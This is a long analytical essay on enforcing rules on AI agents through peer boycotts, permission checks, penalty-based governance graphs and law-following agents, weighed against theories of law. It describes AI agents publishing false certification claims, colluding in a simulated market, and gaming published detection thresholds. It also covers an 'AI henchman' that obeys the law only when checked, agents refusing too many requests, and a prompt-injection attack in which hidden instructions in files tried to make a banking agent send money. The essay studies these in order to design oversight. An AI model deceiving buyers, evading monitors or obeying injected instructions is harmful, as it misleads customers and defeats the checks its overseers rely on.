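The BaMbuti enforced their rules spontaneously, without a separate verification step. They hardly needed one, because everyone could see whose net was in front and agreed that this was wrong. AI agents from different companies seldom see the same things or share the same standards, so Blycha and colleagues are right to add verification, which moves their scheme towards coordinated enforcement. They also note that other scholars have accused Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, and that nobody knows whether disapproval from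 other agents changes how an AI agent behaves.

Like a suspension, a refusal to deal limits the damage even if the agent learns nothing from it. Some firms already refuse on a large scale. Blycha and colleagues report that leading banks have begun to block other companies' AI agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. Such refusals need no ruling or coordination, but they shut out honest agents along with dishonest ones.

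### The water filter again

In the earlier case, the water-filter agent posted its false claim on dozens of unconnected sites. Suppose retailers use purchasing agents to decide which filters to stock, and the retailers, filter makers and laboratories have set up a public register of test certificates, which has no power over anyone.

A rival's agent reports the post to the register. The register checks with the laboratory, gives the filter firm a few days to answer, and publishes its finding that the certificate does not exist. The purchasing agents check the register before every order, so they all learn of the finding at about the same time. They may refuse the new filter but keep ordering replacement cartridges, whose quality nobody disputes, or accept the firm's product claims only with a certificate signed by the laboratory. Once the firm corrects its posts and refunds customers, the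 register closes the case and the retailers return to normal terms.

Software makes this kind of coordination easy, but the boycott still costs money, because a retailer that turns down the cheapest filter pays more for another. Some retailers will be tempted to tell their agents to ignore the register and leave the punishing to others.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the seller can cheat only one buyer in each round, whereas a false post reaches all of them at once. In the earlier example, a seller that cheats both buyers gains 12 and loses only 8 from a one-round joint boycott, so cheating is profitable. The buyers would have to boycott it for two rounds, which would double their own losses. The faster and more widely an AI agent can repeat a false claim, the longer its peers have to exclude it.

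Rival filter makers have the opposite motive. They lose nothing by shutting out a competitor and may win its customers, so they would be willing to boycott the firm whether or not it had lied. When exclusion is too attractive, Hathaway and Shapiro's remedy is to require a judgment before anyone is excluded, and that remedy applies directly here.

Competition law supports the same conclusion. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the exchange violated antitrust law when it told its members to cut their private wire connections to two Dallas securities firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. Retailers that each react on their own to a published ruling face less legal risk than competitors that agree to shut someone out. A register that condemned firms without hearing them would probably not have this advantage.

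### Can peers do without the state?

*The rule of law and game theory* (2014), a post on the blog Political Economy in Public, objects that Hadfield and Weingast treat all law as a coordination problem. Drivers choose a side of the road because others do, and the police hardly matter. But people obey speed limits largely because of cameras and penalty points, so more state coercion means fewer drivers speed.

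The criticism is partly unfair. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, punishers must coordinate and give something up to punish, so their problem differs from agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. Hadfield and Weingast also don't call the state useless. They accept that it transforms legal order, but suspect that law would be hard to sustain if only a state agency enforced it. The speeding example does show a limit of peer enforcement, because motorists don't trade with one another and so can't punish a speeder by withholding trade. Similarly, retailers can punish an AI agent that sells them bad filters, but they have little power over one that harms strangers and sells nothing.

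Historians also dispute how far some traders managed without courts. In a famous example, the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean supposedly kept their agents honest by a shared threat of boycott. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) reexamined the evidence and found that they also took disputes to court, so peer pressure may have been one of several tools they used.

Experiments show more directly what people do when they can punish each other. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 money units and could put any number into a common project. Each unit in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. In half of the rounds, members could then pay to punish each other, and each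 unit spent took three from the target. The groups changed every round, so members who punished a free rider would not benefit if that person contributed more later.

Students punished anyway, and this raised contributions. More than three quarters of them contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model punish only out of self-interest, so this finding suggests that people may be more willing to enforce rules than the model requires. AI agents may not share that willingness.

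The results look worse in other places. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, keeping the groups together for ten rounds (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). People punished free riders in every city, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

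This antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. A correlation across 16 cities cannot establish the cause, but it is a problem for the view that peers can substitute for public institutions, because peer punishment worked worst where a substitute would be most useful. It is less of a problem for Hadfield and Weingast's argument, because the players had no common classifier and each could punish whatever they liked. A rule that allowed sanctions only after a ruling would have blocked much of the damage.

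People sometimes prefer to delegate punishment. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) let participants either punish free riders themselves or pay in advance for a pooled system that did it for them. The pool cost money even when there were no free riders. Most participants still chose it in the version of the game where punishment also applied to people who contributed to the project but not to its enforcement.

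How well people can see each other's contributions also matters. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (2016), Andreas Nicklisch, Kristoffel Grechenig and Christian Thöni let players move between groups with peer punishment and groups where a central authority could punish. When everyone could see exactly what the others had contributed, central punishment did no better than peer punishment. When they could not, many players moved to the central authority, provided that it rarely punished people who cooperated. Buyers of water filters usually lack this kind of information too, because they cannot see whether a laboratory ever tested the product.

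## The case for automated enforcement

Courts, regulators and registers need time to consider a case. In the boycott of the water-filter firm, the register gave the firm a few days to answer, and an AI agent can publish a great many posts in that time. Advocates of automated enforcement want software to apply the rules as fast as agents can break them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents software that checks agents' actions and takes microseconds per decision.

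The number of agents matters as much as speed. In a companion to their market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare two ways of controlling many agents. Inspecting the agents themselves requires examining each one and also each pair, because two agents that are harmless alone may collude. With 1,000 agents, there are 499,500 pairs. Relying on public rules and penalties requires checking those once and then tracking only each agent's status. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of public rules and penalties, because a penalty works only if it outweighs what a violator stands to gain, and that gain may change as more agents join.

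A fixed rule in software also gives the same answer to the same case every time, whereas agents often don't. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran an agent five times on each of 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, succeeded in 29.6% of attempts but got only 8% of the tasks right all five times, so a customer's outcome depended partly on luck.

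Anyone can read a public, machine-readable rule before it applies to them, while a human moderator's habits are much harder to inspect in advance. A deployer can test its agent against the rule, and a regulator can examine the penalties without access to any company's model.

### Refusing an action before it runs

The simplest form of automated enforcement is a permission check, which sits between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, such as publishing a post. The check compares the proposal with a rule and with current records, then either lets it run or returns a refusal with a reason, and the agent can try something else. A check for the water-filter post might look like this:

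```
check(post):
    if mentions_certification(post):
        record = laboratory_register.find(post.certificate_number)
        if record is missing or record.product != post.product or record.expired:
            return REFUSE, "no valid certificate for this product"
    return ALLOW
```

A forged certificate would not help the firm here, because the check consults the laboratory's own register. Yu and colleagues apply the same principle in software that accepts facts only from the user and the results of real tool calls, never from the agent's own statements.

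The airline tasks show why such checks are useful. The simulated booking system would cancel a non-refundable ticket at the agent's request without showing an error, and 78% of the agent's failures were silent mistakes of this kind. Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of the system. One blocked cancellations that the fare rules didn't allow, and the others covered baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent had not read. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although they did not repeat that test. The checks added little in a retail version of the tasks, because the shop's own tools already blocked forbidden orders.

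Nearly all of the benefit came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it refused. Another check was right only 5% of the time it refused, so it blocked about 19 permitted actions for every forbidden one. Someone looking only at the overall success rate would have missed these wrong refusals, because the rate went up anyway.

If one of these checks crashed, the action went ahead. That keeps software bugs from blocking honest agents, but on the marketing platform it would let every false certification through whenever the laboratory's register was offline.

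Writing checks by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had a language model read the written policy and propose rules, which ordinary code tested before use. On the airline tasks, 66.3% of the agent's changes to bookings and records broke the policy without these checks, compared with 2.6% with them. The number of changes that complied with the policy fell only slightly, from 119 to 113.

### Penalties that software applies

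A governance graph lets an agent act and responds afterwards. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues store their graph in a file called the manifest, which also sets the size of each penalty and the conditions for recovery. The system publishes the manifest before any agent acts, along with a digital fingerprint that identifies the version in force.

Each rule in the manifest has six parts, following a scheme that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. On the marketing platform, a rule might state that a marketing agent (who) must not (kind of duty) publish (action) a certification claim (object) when the laboratory's register has no matching certificate (condition), or else the agent's status changes from active to warned (consequence). Most rules in an agent's prompt include no consequence, so they depend on the agent's willingness to follow them.

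In the simulated market, two firms each produced two goods. The Oracle used fixed formulas and no language model to check for firms changing their output in step, output staying suspiciously similar across firms, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on a single product. When a measure crossed its threshold, the Oracle opened a case, and the policy program requested a change in status, such as from warned to fined.

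The Controller checks that the manifest lists the move, that the agent is in the right state for it, and that any waiting period has ended. During the experiment, it rejected 244 suspension requests because the suspicious conduct had not lasted long enough. The log records both blocked and completed moves, each with its case number and manifest version, so an auditor can replay the decision.

A warning carries no fine. Fines start at 35% of the firm's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed number of rounds, such as five. After two rounds of better conduct, a firm earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level, but it can't use the credit while the market is too concentrated. Every round, each firm receives a notice showing its own status, its rival's status and how many clean rounds it still needs. This arrangement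 reduced collusion in the experiment, whereas a written ban without penalties did not reliably do so.

The number of states in the graph is a matter of judgment. A graph with only "active" and "suspended" is easy to understand, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that it punishes a small slip as heavily as systematic fraud. Their four-state graph can distinguish between the two, but someone has to choose at least 18 settings correctly, and a mistake can create a loophole. If warnings carry no fine and lapse with time, a marketing agent can publish a false claim, wait for the warning to lapse, and publish another without ever paying a fine.

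### Agents that refuse to break the law

Permission checks and governance graphs work from outside the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building compliance into the agent itself. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so is advantageous, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. A henchman would leave the false certification out of its posts only on platforms that check certificates.

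The law would impose duties on such agents directly, without giving them the rights of a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent could have duties with few rights, just as young children have rights with few duties. They write that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, the law could reasonably require a knife to retract its blade if it could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder. Developers and principals would still be responsible for ensuring that their agents follow the law, and in high-stakes settings they might have to demonstrate this before deployment.

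The argument is strongest for governments, because legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits and so weakens the threat of punishment afterwards. A soldier has a duty to refuse a president's order to assassinate an election rival, but an AI agent in the same position would have no such duty unless the law created one. O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain about private business, and they prioritise criminal law, constitutional law and basic rules on civil wrongs over more specialised law. A misleading advertisement for a water filter is therefore a borderline case for their proposal.

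Before a permission check or a governance graph can enforce a rule, someone has to reduce the rule to conditions that software can test. A law-following agent would read the law itself. Much of that law is open-textured, meaning that it leaves room for judgment about cases it doesn't list. Consumer law, for example, forbids misleading claims without listing every way to mislead, and it generally tolerates obvious exaggeration. To enforce that law on itself, the agent has to judge whether "top marks in independent tests" is misleading or an obvious exaggeration, and withhold its post if the claim is misleading.

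Automated enforcement is more feasible than it was a few years ago. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Language models also come fairly close to people in judging what is reasonable. Like human jurors, they give more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs.

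*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to a related proposal, for AI agents that follow treaties. It argues that a model policing its own actions by reasoning about the law is "merely advanced prompt engineering", whereas access controls are a real constraint. This underrates training, which can shape a model's behaviour across many different prompts. But if the agent misjudges the law, nothing else stops the post. The agent can also get the facts wrong, and may publish the claim in good faith if it wrongly believes that the laboratory certified the filter.

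The three mechanisms would handle variations on the water-filter post differently.

| The post | Permission check | Governance graph | Law-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a certificate that does not exist | Refuses the post | Lets it appear, then warns the agent | Does not publish it, if it knows the facts |
| Claims "top marks in independent tests" that never took place | Lets it appear, because it doesn't mention certification | Opens no case, for the same reason | Does not publish it, because it would mislead buyers |
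| Cites a genuine certificate that the laboratory has not yet registered | Refuses an honest post | Warns an honest agent | Publishes it |
| Relies on a forged certificate from the firm | Refuses the post | Lets it appear, then warns the agent | May publish it, unless it checks with the laboratory |

### When the code does not fit the case

Critics of automated enforcement argue that nobody can write a rule in code that suits every case, and Yu and colleagues found many examples. One policy told the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. A human clerk would have understood the purpose of the policy and looked the customer up.

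Testing catches many of these mistakes. Ordinary code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones because of structural defects. Replaying old conversations showed that one rule from an early version would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly.

A rule can also work exactly as written and still give the wrong result. In a simulated bank, attackers hid instructions in the files and messages that an agent read, to try to make it send them money. Yu and colleagues' rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, which cut the attacks' success rate from 46.5% to zero. But the rule also blocked a user from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 runs, the agent diverted money to the wrong person, which the rule allowed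 because the user had paid that person before.

Sometimes the programmer has to settle a question that the policy leaves open. The airline policy required the customer's confirmation before a change, but it was unclear whether one confirmation could cover a batch of changes. The share of the unchecked agent's changes that broke the policy was 66.3% if each change needed its own confirmation and 36.8% if batch confirmations counted. Human staff might handle this differently from one customer to the next. Code applies one reading to everyone, which makes a bad choice more harmful but also easier to find and correct.

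Detectors are similarly limited, because they find only what someone built them to find. An Oracle that compares certification claims with a laboratory's register won't open a case about invented customer reviews. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid accusing honest firms, accepting that they would miss some collusion in the early rounds. They also acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. Publishing the rules helps honest deployers comply, but dishonest ones can use the same rules to work out how much they can get away with.

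### Letting a model or a person decide

One remedy is to have a language model read the rule and the case and decide, as a human moderator would. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports a small test in which a language model and two sets of coded rules each judged all 20 cases correctly. But the researchers designed the cases alongside the rules, so the test is weak evidence of performance on cases that nobody foresaw.

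Using a language model to enforce rules also gives up some of the advantages of automation. When Yu and colleagues had one read the whole conversation before every change, the simulations took 74% longer on average. The model's decisions can't all be predicted from its instructions, and they may change when the operator switches to another model. On the marketing platform, a dishonest firm could also hide instructions in a post for the model to approve it.

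*ActGov* (2026) describes a compromise in which the language model only extracts facts, and fixed rules make the decision. The weak point in the pseudocode above is `mentions_certification`. A list of forbidden words would miss "top marks in independent tests", but a language model could recognise it as a claim that needs evidence. The rest of the check could stay as it is. The model might still get a fact wrong, but an auditor could see exactly which one.

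Law-following agents leave much more to the model's judgment. Consider a rule that sellers must disclose payment for any endorsement by "a person". If the water-filter firm pays for an endorsement from an AI character, its agent has to disclose the payment if it follows the rule's purpose, but not if it follows the text. Participants in the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe raised the question of whether agents should follow text or purpose, but did not settle it. A developer that trains an odd reading of the rule into a popular model affects every firm that uses it, whereas a human lawyer with the same reading affects a few clients.

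The workshop also discussed whether people want such thorough compliance. Drivers who approve of speed limits still resent perfect enforcement, and some laws are tolerable partly because nobody enforces them fully. Agents can become less useful by refusing too many requests, or allow harm by refusing too few. They can also pick up biases. An agent that had learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man's request but accept the same request from a woman.

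The other remedy is to send difficult cases to a person. The permission system in *Agentao* (2026) can allow an action, deny it, or ask for confirmation. It applies its strictest safety limits first, so that a broad permission elsewhere cannot override them. On the marketing platform, the check could hold a post with an unregistered certificate until a reviewer calls the laboratory. The honest firm in the table would then get its post published after a short delay.

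People cannot review many posts, though. If agents publish 100,000 posts a day and the software refers 1% of them to reviewers, then at three minutes per post, reviewing them takes 50 hours a day, or more than six people working full time. A platform can reduce the load by referring fewer posts, but it then relies more on the software to identify the difficult ones. If the software classifies "top marks in independent tests" with high confidence as a claim that needs no evidence, the post is published without human review.

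## Whether automated enforcement can count as law

When a platform's software suspends a marketing agent without human review, the firm behind the agent could compare the suspension to a conviction or to a locked door. People expect fair notice, reasons and a chance to appeal from a legal system, but not from a door.

Enforcement software and the rules it applies could together be a legal order, a tool that a legal order uses (like a speed camera), or a mere physical constraint. Calling the system law would not make it fair. Blycha and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill for the point that enacting a principle as law does not show that it is just.

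### Three tests for law

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described law as a union of primary and secondary rules. Primary rules require or forbid conduct; a ban on deceiving customers is one example. A small community could live by primary rules alone, but its members would have no agreed way to settle what the rules are, change them, or decide whether someone has broken one. Secondary rules fill these gaps. A rule of recognition identifies the valid rules (in Britain, roughly, whatever Parliament enacts), rules of change set out who may alter them, and rules of adjudication establish who decides disputes and how.

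Hart also required officials to accept the secondary rules as a shared standard and to criticise each other for departing from them. He called this attitude the internal point of view. Ordinary people, however, may obey for any reason, including fear.

Lon Fuller proposed a different test in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He called law "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules" and set eight requirements for it. Rules must be general, public, prospective (applying only to future conduct), clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must act on the rules as announced. For Fuller, a system that fails completely on any one of these is not a legal system, but lesser failures are a matter of degree. He recognized legal systems inside clubs, churches and universities, so a private platform could have one too.

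A third test is whether the people governed by the rules can disobey them. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, argue that a demand guides conduct only if the people it addresses could still refuse to comply. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, says more bluntly that a "law" nobody can disobey is really "discipline or administration".

### What "code is law" meant

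Nobody in this debate denies that software controls behaviour. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the point famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the source of the slogan "code is law". He argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Online, the architecture is software. To reduce false certification claims, for example, a legislature could fine the firms, other marketers could shame them, or the platform could charge more for posts containing such claims. The platform could also make its form reject any certification claim that lacks a certificate number.

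Lessig's slogan "code is law" was a claim about regulation. He did not mean that software meets a philosophical definition of law, or that people may do whatever the software lets them do. Diver (2022) recounts in *Digisprudence* that Lessig was worried about the power of those who write the code. He feared that governments would get them to build in back doors, and he wanted open source code so that people could see what was regulating them.

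Some blockchain enthusiasts later took the slogan more literally. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was rightfully theirs because the code permitted the withdrawal. A month later, most of the network switched to new software that returned the funds, while a minority kept using the old ledger. Most users evidently thought they could overrule the code, although nothing in the fund's program gave them that power.

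### The case that a barrier guides nobody

The English legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing products and places so that people cannot act in unwanted ways. A golf cart that uses GPS to stay on its path is one example. His paper *In the year 2061* (2015) predicts that this will become a significant way of regulating people alongside law and morality.

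After a drone sighting closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, some people wanted a wider no-fly zone, and the government extended it to three miles. Others wanted technology that would stop drones from getting near an airport. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, uses the episode to show two ways of thinking about regulation. A no-fly zone is a rule about what pilots ought to do. Brownsword does not regard an effective barrier as a norm, because it only determines what pilots can do.

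According to Diver, Brownsword worries that people who can never choose to do wrong will lose their sensitivity to moral reasons. Perfect enforcement would also leave no room for civil disobedience, which has sometimes led to better laws.

Mireille Hildebrandt raises a different objection, about interpretation. Normally a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and an independent court makes the final decision on what it means. When a rule is written as code, the programmer has to choose one precise meaning for every term in advance. Hildebrandt writes in *Code-Driven Law* (2020) that code folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke". A court can use words like "reasonable" and "good faith" to deal with events that nobody foresaw, but code allows only the exceptions written into it.

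Suppose a firm wants to post a claim about its water filter, but the laboratory that tested the filter has merged with another and its old certificates have disappeared from the register. A judge would ask whether the claim was true and whether it misled anyone, while a permission check would block the post because the certificate is missing. The programmer could add an exception for mergers, but that wouldn't help a firm whose laboratory lost its certificates in a flood.

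Hildebrandt thinks that legal rules are robust partly because people can contest them, and that a court has to balance certainty against justice and the purpose of the rule. Diver uses the term "computational legalism" for a system in which people follow rules without thinking about them because the software leaves them no other option. Private companies write many of these rules without the procedures that constrain a legislature.

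Brownsword's moral worry mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, since firms don't deploy marketing agents to develop the agents' moral character, and a firm's staff can still choose whether to lie elsewhere. But Hildebrandt's objection applies just as much, because a firm loses sales when the software blocks an honest post, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Ződi and Bódig offer a partial reply. They argue that although a barrier doesn't guide those who run into it, the law still guides the people who design, own and control the barrier. If a law requires platforms to check certificates, agents can't evade the check, but a platform can break the law by not installing it. They also think the critics compare code too narrowly with old fields of law such as crime and contract. Modern states already control much conduct closely and in advance, for instance through safety standards for buildings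 and vehicles.

This makes it easy to see a permission check as a tool of law, but it doesn't answer Hildebrandt's point, because the firm still needs someone to hear its complaint about what the rule means. She accepts that courts can review the output of such systems if the systems remain under the rule of law, and she expects a lot of litigation.

### What people can build around the software

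Defenders of automated enforcement can accept much of this and still argue that software may be part of a legal order. A platform can publish each rule in plain words alongside the code, record the reasons for every penalty, follow a fixed procedure for changing the rules, and let a person hear appeals and overturn the software's decisions.

Hadfield and Weingast's account of legal order supports the view that automated enforcement can count as law, because it doesn't require a human punisher. If retailers' purchasing agents automatically stop ordering from a condemned seller, the seller loses just as much as it would if people made the decision. But automation does change how buyers show support for the system. In their model, a buyer shows the others that it still supports the system by joining a boycott. When software joins automatically, the evidence of support is the retailer's decision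 to keep the software switched on.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) treat laws as norms that people can state as explicit rules, and they too allow for either centralised or decentralised sanctions. But in their account a norm depends on a pattern of approval and disapproval, and a barrier that silently prevents a breach conveys neither.

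*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on Fuller to design institutions for a network of AI agents that deal with one another. It extends the governance graph so that the system would explain each breach by identifying the rule, the facts that show it was broken, and the smallest change that would have made the action lawful. In the paper's example, an agent signs a full-time employment contract with a 16-year-old. The explanation includes the ban on such contracts and two ways to comply, which are offering part-time work or waiting until the person is an adult.

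Such a notice would explain far more than many human moderators do. A firm that received one would know what to fix and what to dispute, which would help meet Fuller's demands for public and clear rules. So far, though, this is only a design, illustrated with an invented example.

Another part of the design fits Fuller badly. To check compliance quickly, Chaffer and colleagues compare an agent's decisions, A, with those that the rules allow, B, using a measure of overlap from computer vision:

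overlap = (items in both A and B) ÷ (items in either A or B).

The agent passes if the overlap reaches a threshold, which would be 1 in fields such as medicine and law enforcement but could be lower elsewhere. An agent that satisfies nine of ten applicable rules scores 0.9, so it would pass at a threshold of 0.9 even if the tenth rule forbids fraud. An official who announced ten rules but enforced any nine would fail Fuller's last requirement. The paper is also inconsistent about what the measure compares. In one passage, high overlap with restricted conduct signals a violation, and in the next, high overlap with lawful conduct signals compliance.

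Chaffer and colleagues propose agents that internalize legal and ethical norms and vote on whether a joint outcome respects them. They call this "the internal morality of institutional AI". They borrow Fuller's idea that maintaining a legal system is a cooperative task that no single authority can do alone. But Fuller's "internal morality of law" was a list of eight requirements that bind those who make and apply the rules. The idea of agents that have absorbed the rules is closer to Hart's internal point of view.

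Appeals are harder to automate than penalties. Federico Ast, founder of the online dispute service Kleros, and Bruno Deffains derived six properties of a legal order from Hadfield and Weingast's work. Software can easily provide some of them, such as stability and impersonality, but it is much less suited to resolving ambiguity and letting the rules evolve, and Kleros uses human jurors.

In an early test of Kleros, users submitted pictures of dogs to a list, and anyone could put down a deposit to challenge a picture. Kleros offered a reward to anyone who got an image that clearly showed a cat onto the list. One user succeeded with a picture of a white cat in the snow, but Kleros refused to pay because the cat wasn't clear enough, and the jurors agreed. Chaffer and colleagues note that it was unmistakably a cat. The software provided the escrow and enforced the ruling, but people decided what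 "clearly" meant, which is roughly the division of labour Hildebrandt wants. The court was far from ideal, however, because Kleros was a party to a case that its own jurors decided.

### From policy to protocol

All these proposals assume that a responsible person can be found behind the agent or the software. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) considers agents for which this is not true. An anonymous developer can take a freely available model, run it on computers rented from many strangers, and give it a cryptocurrency wallet to pay its own bills.

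They argue that ordinary regulation works by directing rules at someone. The regulator has to identify that person, detect the breach, have jurisdiction, and get a response that changes what the system does. With decentralised AI, there may be no such person, or that person may be unable to stop the system. The second problem arose with Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024.

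Hu and Rong therefore want to move governance from policies to protocols, the technical rules that agents must follow to interact at all. They call policies regulative and protocols constitutive, a distinction they take from the philosopher John Searle. Regulative rules govern something people would do anyway, as table manners govern eating, while constitutive rules create the activity, as the rules of chess create castling.

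ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain, and neither is mature. ERC-8004 sets up registries of agents' identities and reputations, and an agent that hasn't registered cannot be discovered through them or build a reputation there. ERC-8183 releases payment for a job only after an evaluator confirms the work.

This approach does not prevent ordinary fraud. For example, a protocol could define the sale of a water filter as complete only when a laboratory confirms the test result. If the laboratory lies, the sale is still valid under the protocol, just as a chess move is legal even if the player took a bribe to make it. Someone still has to make and enforce a regulative rule against false confirmations.

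Nobody could switch Tornado Cash off, but Hu and Rong acknowledge that ordinary legal sanctions still sharply reduced its use because intermediaries complied. Most business agents are very different. The water-filter firm, for example, has a name and a bank account, so policy can still reach it.

Hu and Rong don't claim that a protocol is automatically legitimate. They set four conditions:

- **Legitimacy:** someone with the authority to do so has approved the constraints.
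- **Contestability:** people can challenge and revise the protocol, for example through upgrades or rules that expire.
- **Transparency:** readable documents explain the values and trade-offs in the design, in addition to open code.
- **Non-domination:** no designer, wealthy token-holder or powerful operator can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

Contestability and transparency overlap with what Hart and Fuller require. The other two conditions are stricter than Hart's test, which can count a dictator's decrees as law. Hu and Rong admit that no existing proposal resolves the problem of legitimacy. A blockchain that stops a government from tampering with a rule can also stop everyone else from correcting a bad one. Building regulations get their authority from a legislature, but a protocol may have no such source or, as Hu and Rong point out, may keep running after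 that source is gone.

### Testing the three mechanisms

The table shows the results of applying the tests to a permission check, a governance graph and a law-following agent. These results are for a case where a platform runs the first two and has added nothing else around them.

| Test | Permission check | Governance graph | Law-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart: primary rules | Carries out a rule that someone else has to state | Yes, in a published file | Takes them from existing law |
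| Hart: recognition | No | Yes, a digital fingerprint identifies the version in force | Relies on the state's |
| Hart: change | Whoever can edit the code | People write the file, but no procedure binds them | Legislatures change the law; the developer updates the agent |
| Hart: adjudication | No | Software decides, with no appeal | Courts, usually afterwards |
| Fuller: general and public | General; public only if the platform publishes it | Yes | The law is; the agent's reading of it may not be |
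| Fuller: prospective and stable | If the platform gives notice of changes | Yes, while one version is in force | The law usually is; a new model may read it differently |
| Fuller: clear and consistent | Precise, but checks can conflict | Mostly | As much as the law is |
| Fuller: possible to obey | Usually | Usually | As much as the law is |
| Fuller: enforced as announced | Matches the code, perhaps not the written policy | An auditor can check the log, but detectors miss breaches | Depends on the model's judgment |
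| Can the addressee disobey? | The agent can't | Yes, at a price | Yes, since training makes disobedience less likely, not impossible |

A permission check is not a legal order on any of these theories. If it carries out a rule that has legal standing, it is a tool of a legal order. Otherwise it is a constraint, although a check that gives a reason for refusing is more helpful than one that only blocks the action. Fuller's requirements are still useful for finding faults in a check. For example, Yu and colleagues' airline authentication rule required the impossible because it blocked the tools needed to obey it. Software always follows its code, but the code may not match the announced rule, so the platform has to compare the check's decisions with the written policy.

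In *Technological management and the rule of law* (2016), Brownsword examined whether Fuller's principles could apply to automated enforcement. According to Diver, Brownsword turned the demand for public rules into a demand for public debate before anyone introduces such a system. Diver objects that this tests the decision to use code rather than the code itself, and that companies have little incentive to consult the people affected. Testing both the decision and the code seems worthwhile, because a platform could consult advertisers about certificate checks and still write a faulty check.

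The governance graph comes much closer to being a legal order. An agent can choose to publish a false claim and take the penalty. The agent may not understand rules in the relevant sense, but the firm certainly does, and it can tell its agent whether to comply. To become a legal order, the platform would have to add a binding procedure for changing the rules and an appeal to someone with the power to reverse a penalty. To satisfy Hildebrandt, that person would also have to be free to reconsider what the rule means, not just rerun the same calculation.

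Even then, the system would have to meet Hart's condition about officials. The software can't accept a rule as a standard, so the platform's staff have to. If they quietly reinstate large advertisers whenever the graph suspends them, the system fails Hart's test even though the code works. If they follow the rules even against their own commercial interests, Fuller could call the result a small legal system, like that of a university. Someone who reserves the word "law" for states would call it private regulation, or a tool of state law where a statute requires the appeal. Of the three cases, this is the only one where the answer really depends on one's theory of law.

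A law-following agent is not a legal order either, because it is a subject of someone else's, though it might be an unusually good subject. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents designed to take Hart's internal point of view would be disposed to comply even without sanctions, and that this attitude could also affect how they comply. For example, a marketing agent designed this way might not look for wording that gets past a certificate check. Hart's test requires only officials to accept the rules, so it makes little difference to the test whether a model truly accepts a rule or only behaves as if it did.

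The agent takes on part of an official's job when it refuses its principal's instructions. It interprets the law and applies it at the same time, which is what troubles Hildebrandt about code. Nobody can read its interpretation in advance. The firm can post the advertisement by hand or find another agent. If a court later rules that the advertisement was lawful, the developer may still have to retrain or instruct the model before other firms' agents stop refusing to post similar ones.

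## Whether penalties deter AI agents

A governance graph lets an agent break a rule and then penalizes the breach. This works only if the penalty changes what somebody does. Central and peer enforcement mostly depend on the same condition, since regulators threaten fines, platforms threaten suspension and retailers threaten to buy elsewhere. Regimentation doesn't, because a permission check stops a false claim whether or not the agent responds to threats. If threatened penalties had no effect on AI agents, platforms would have to rely much more on barriers, even for rules that barriers enforce badly.

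### How large a penalty has to be

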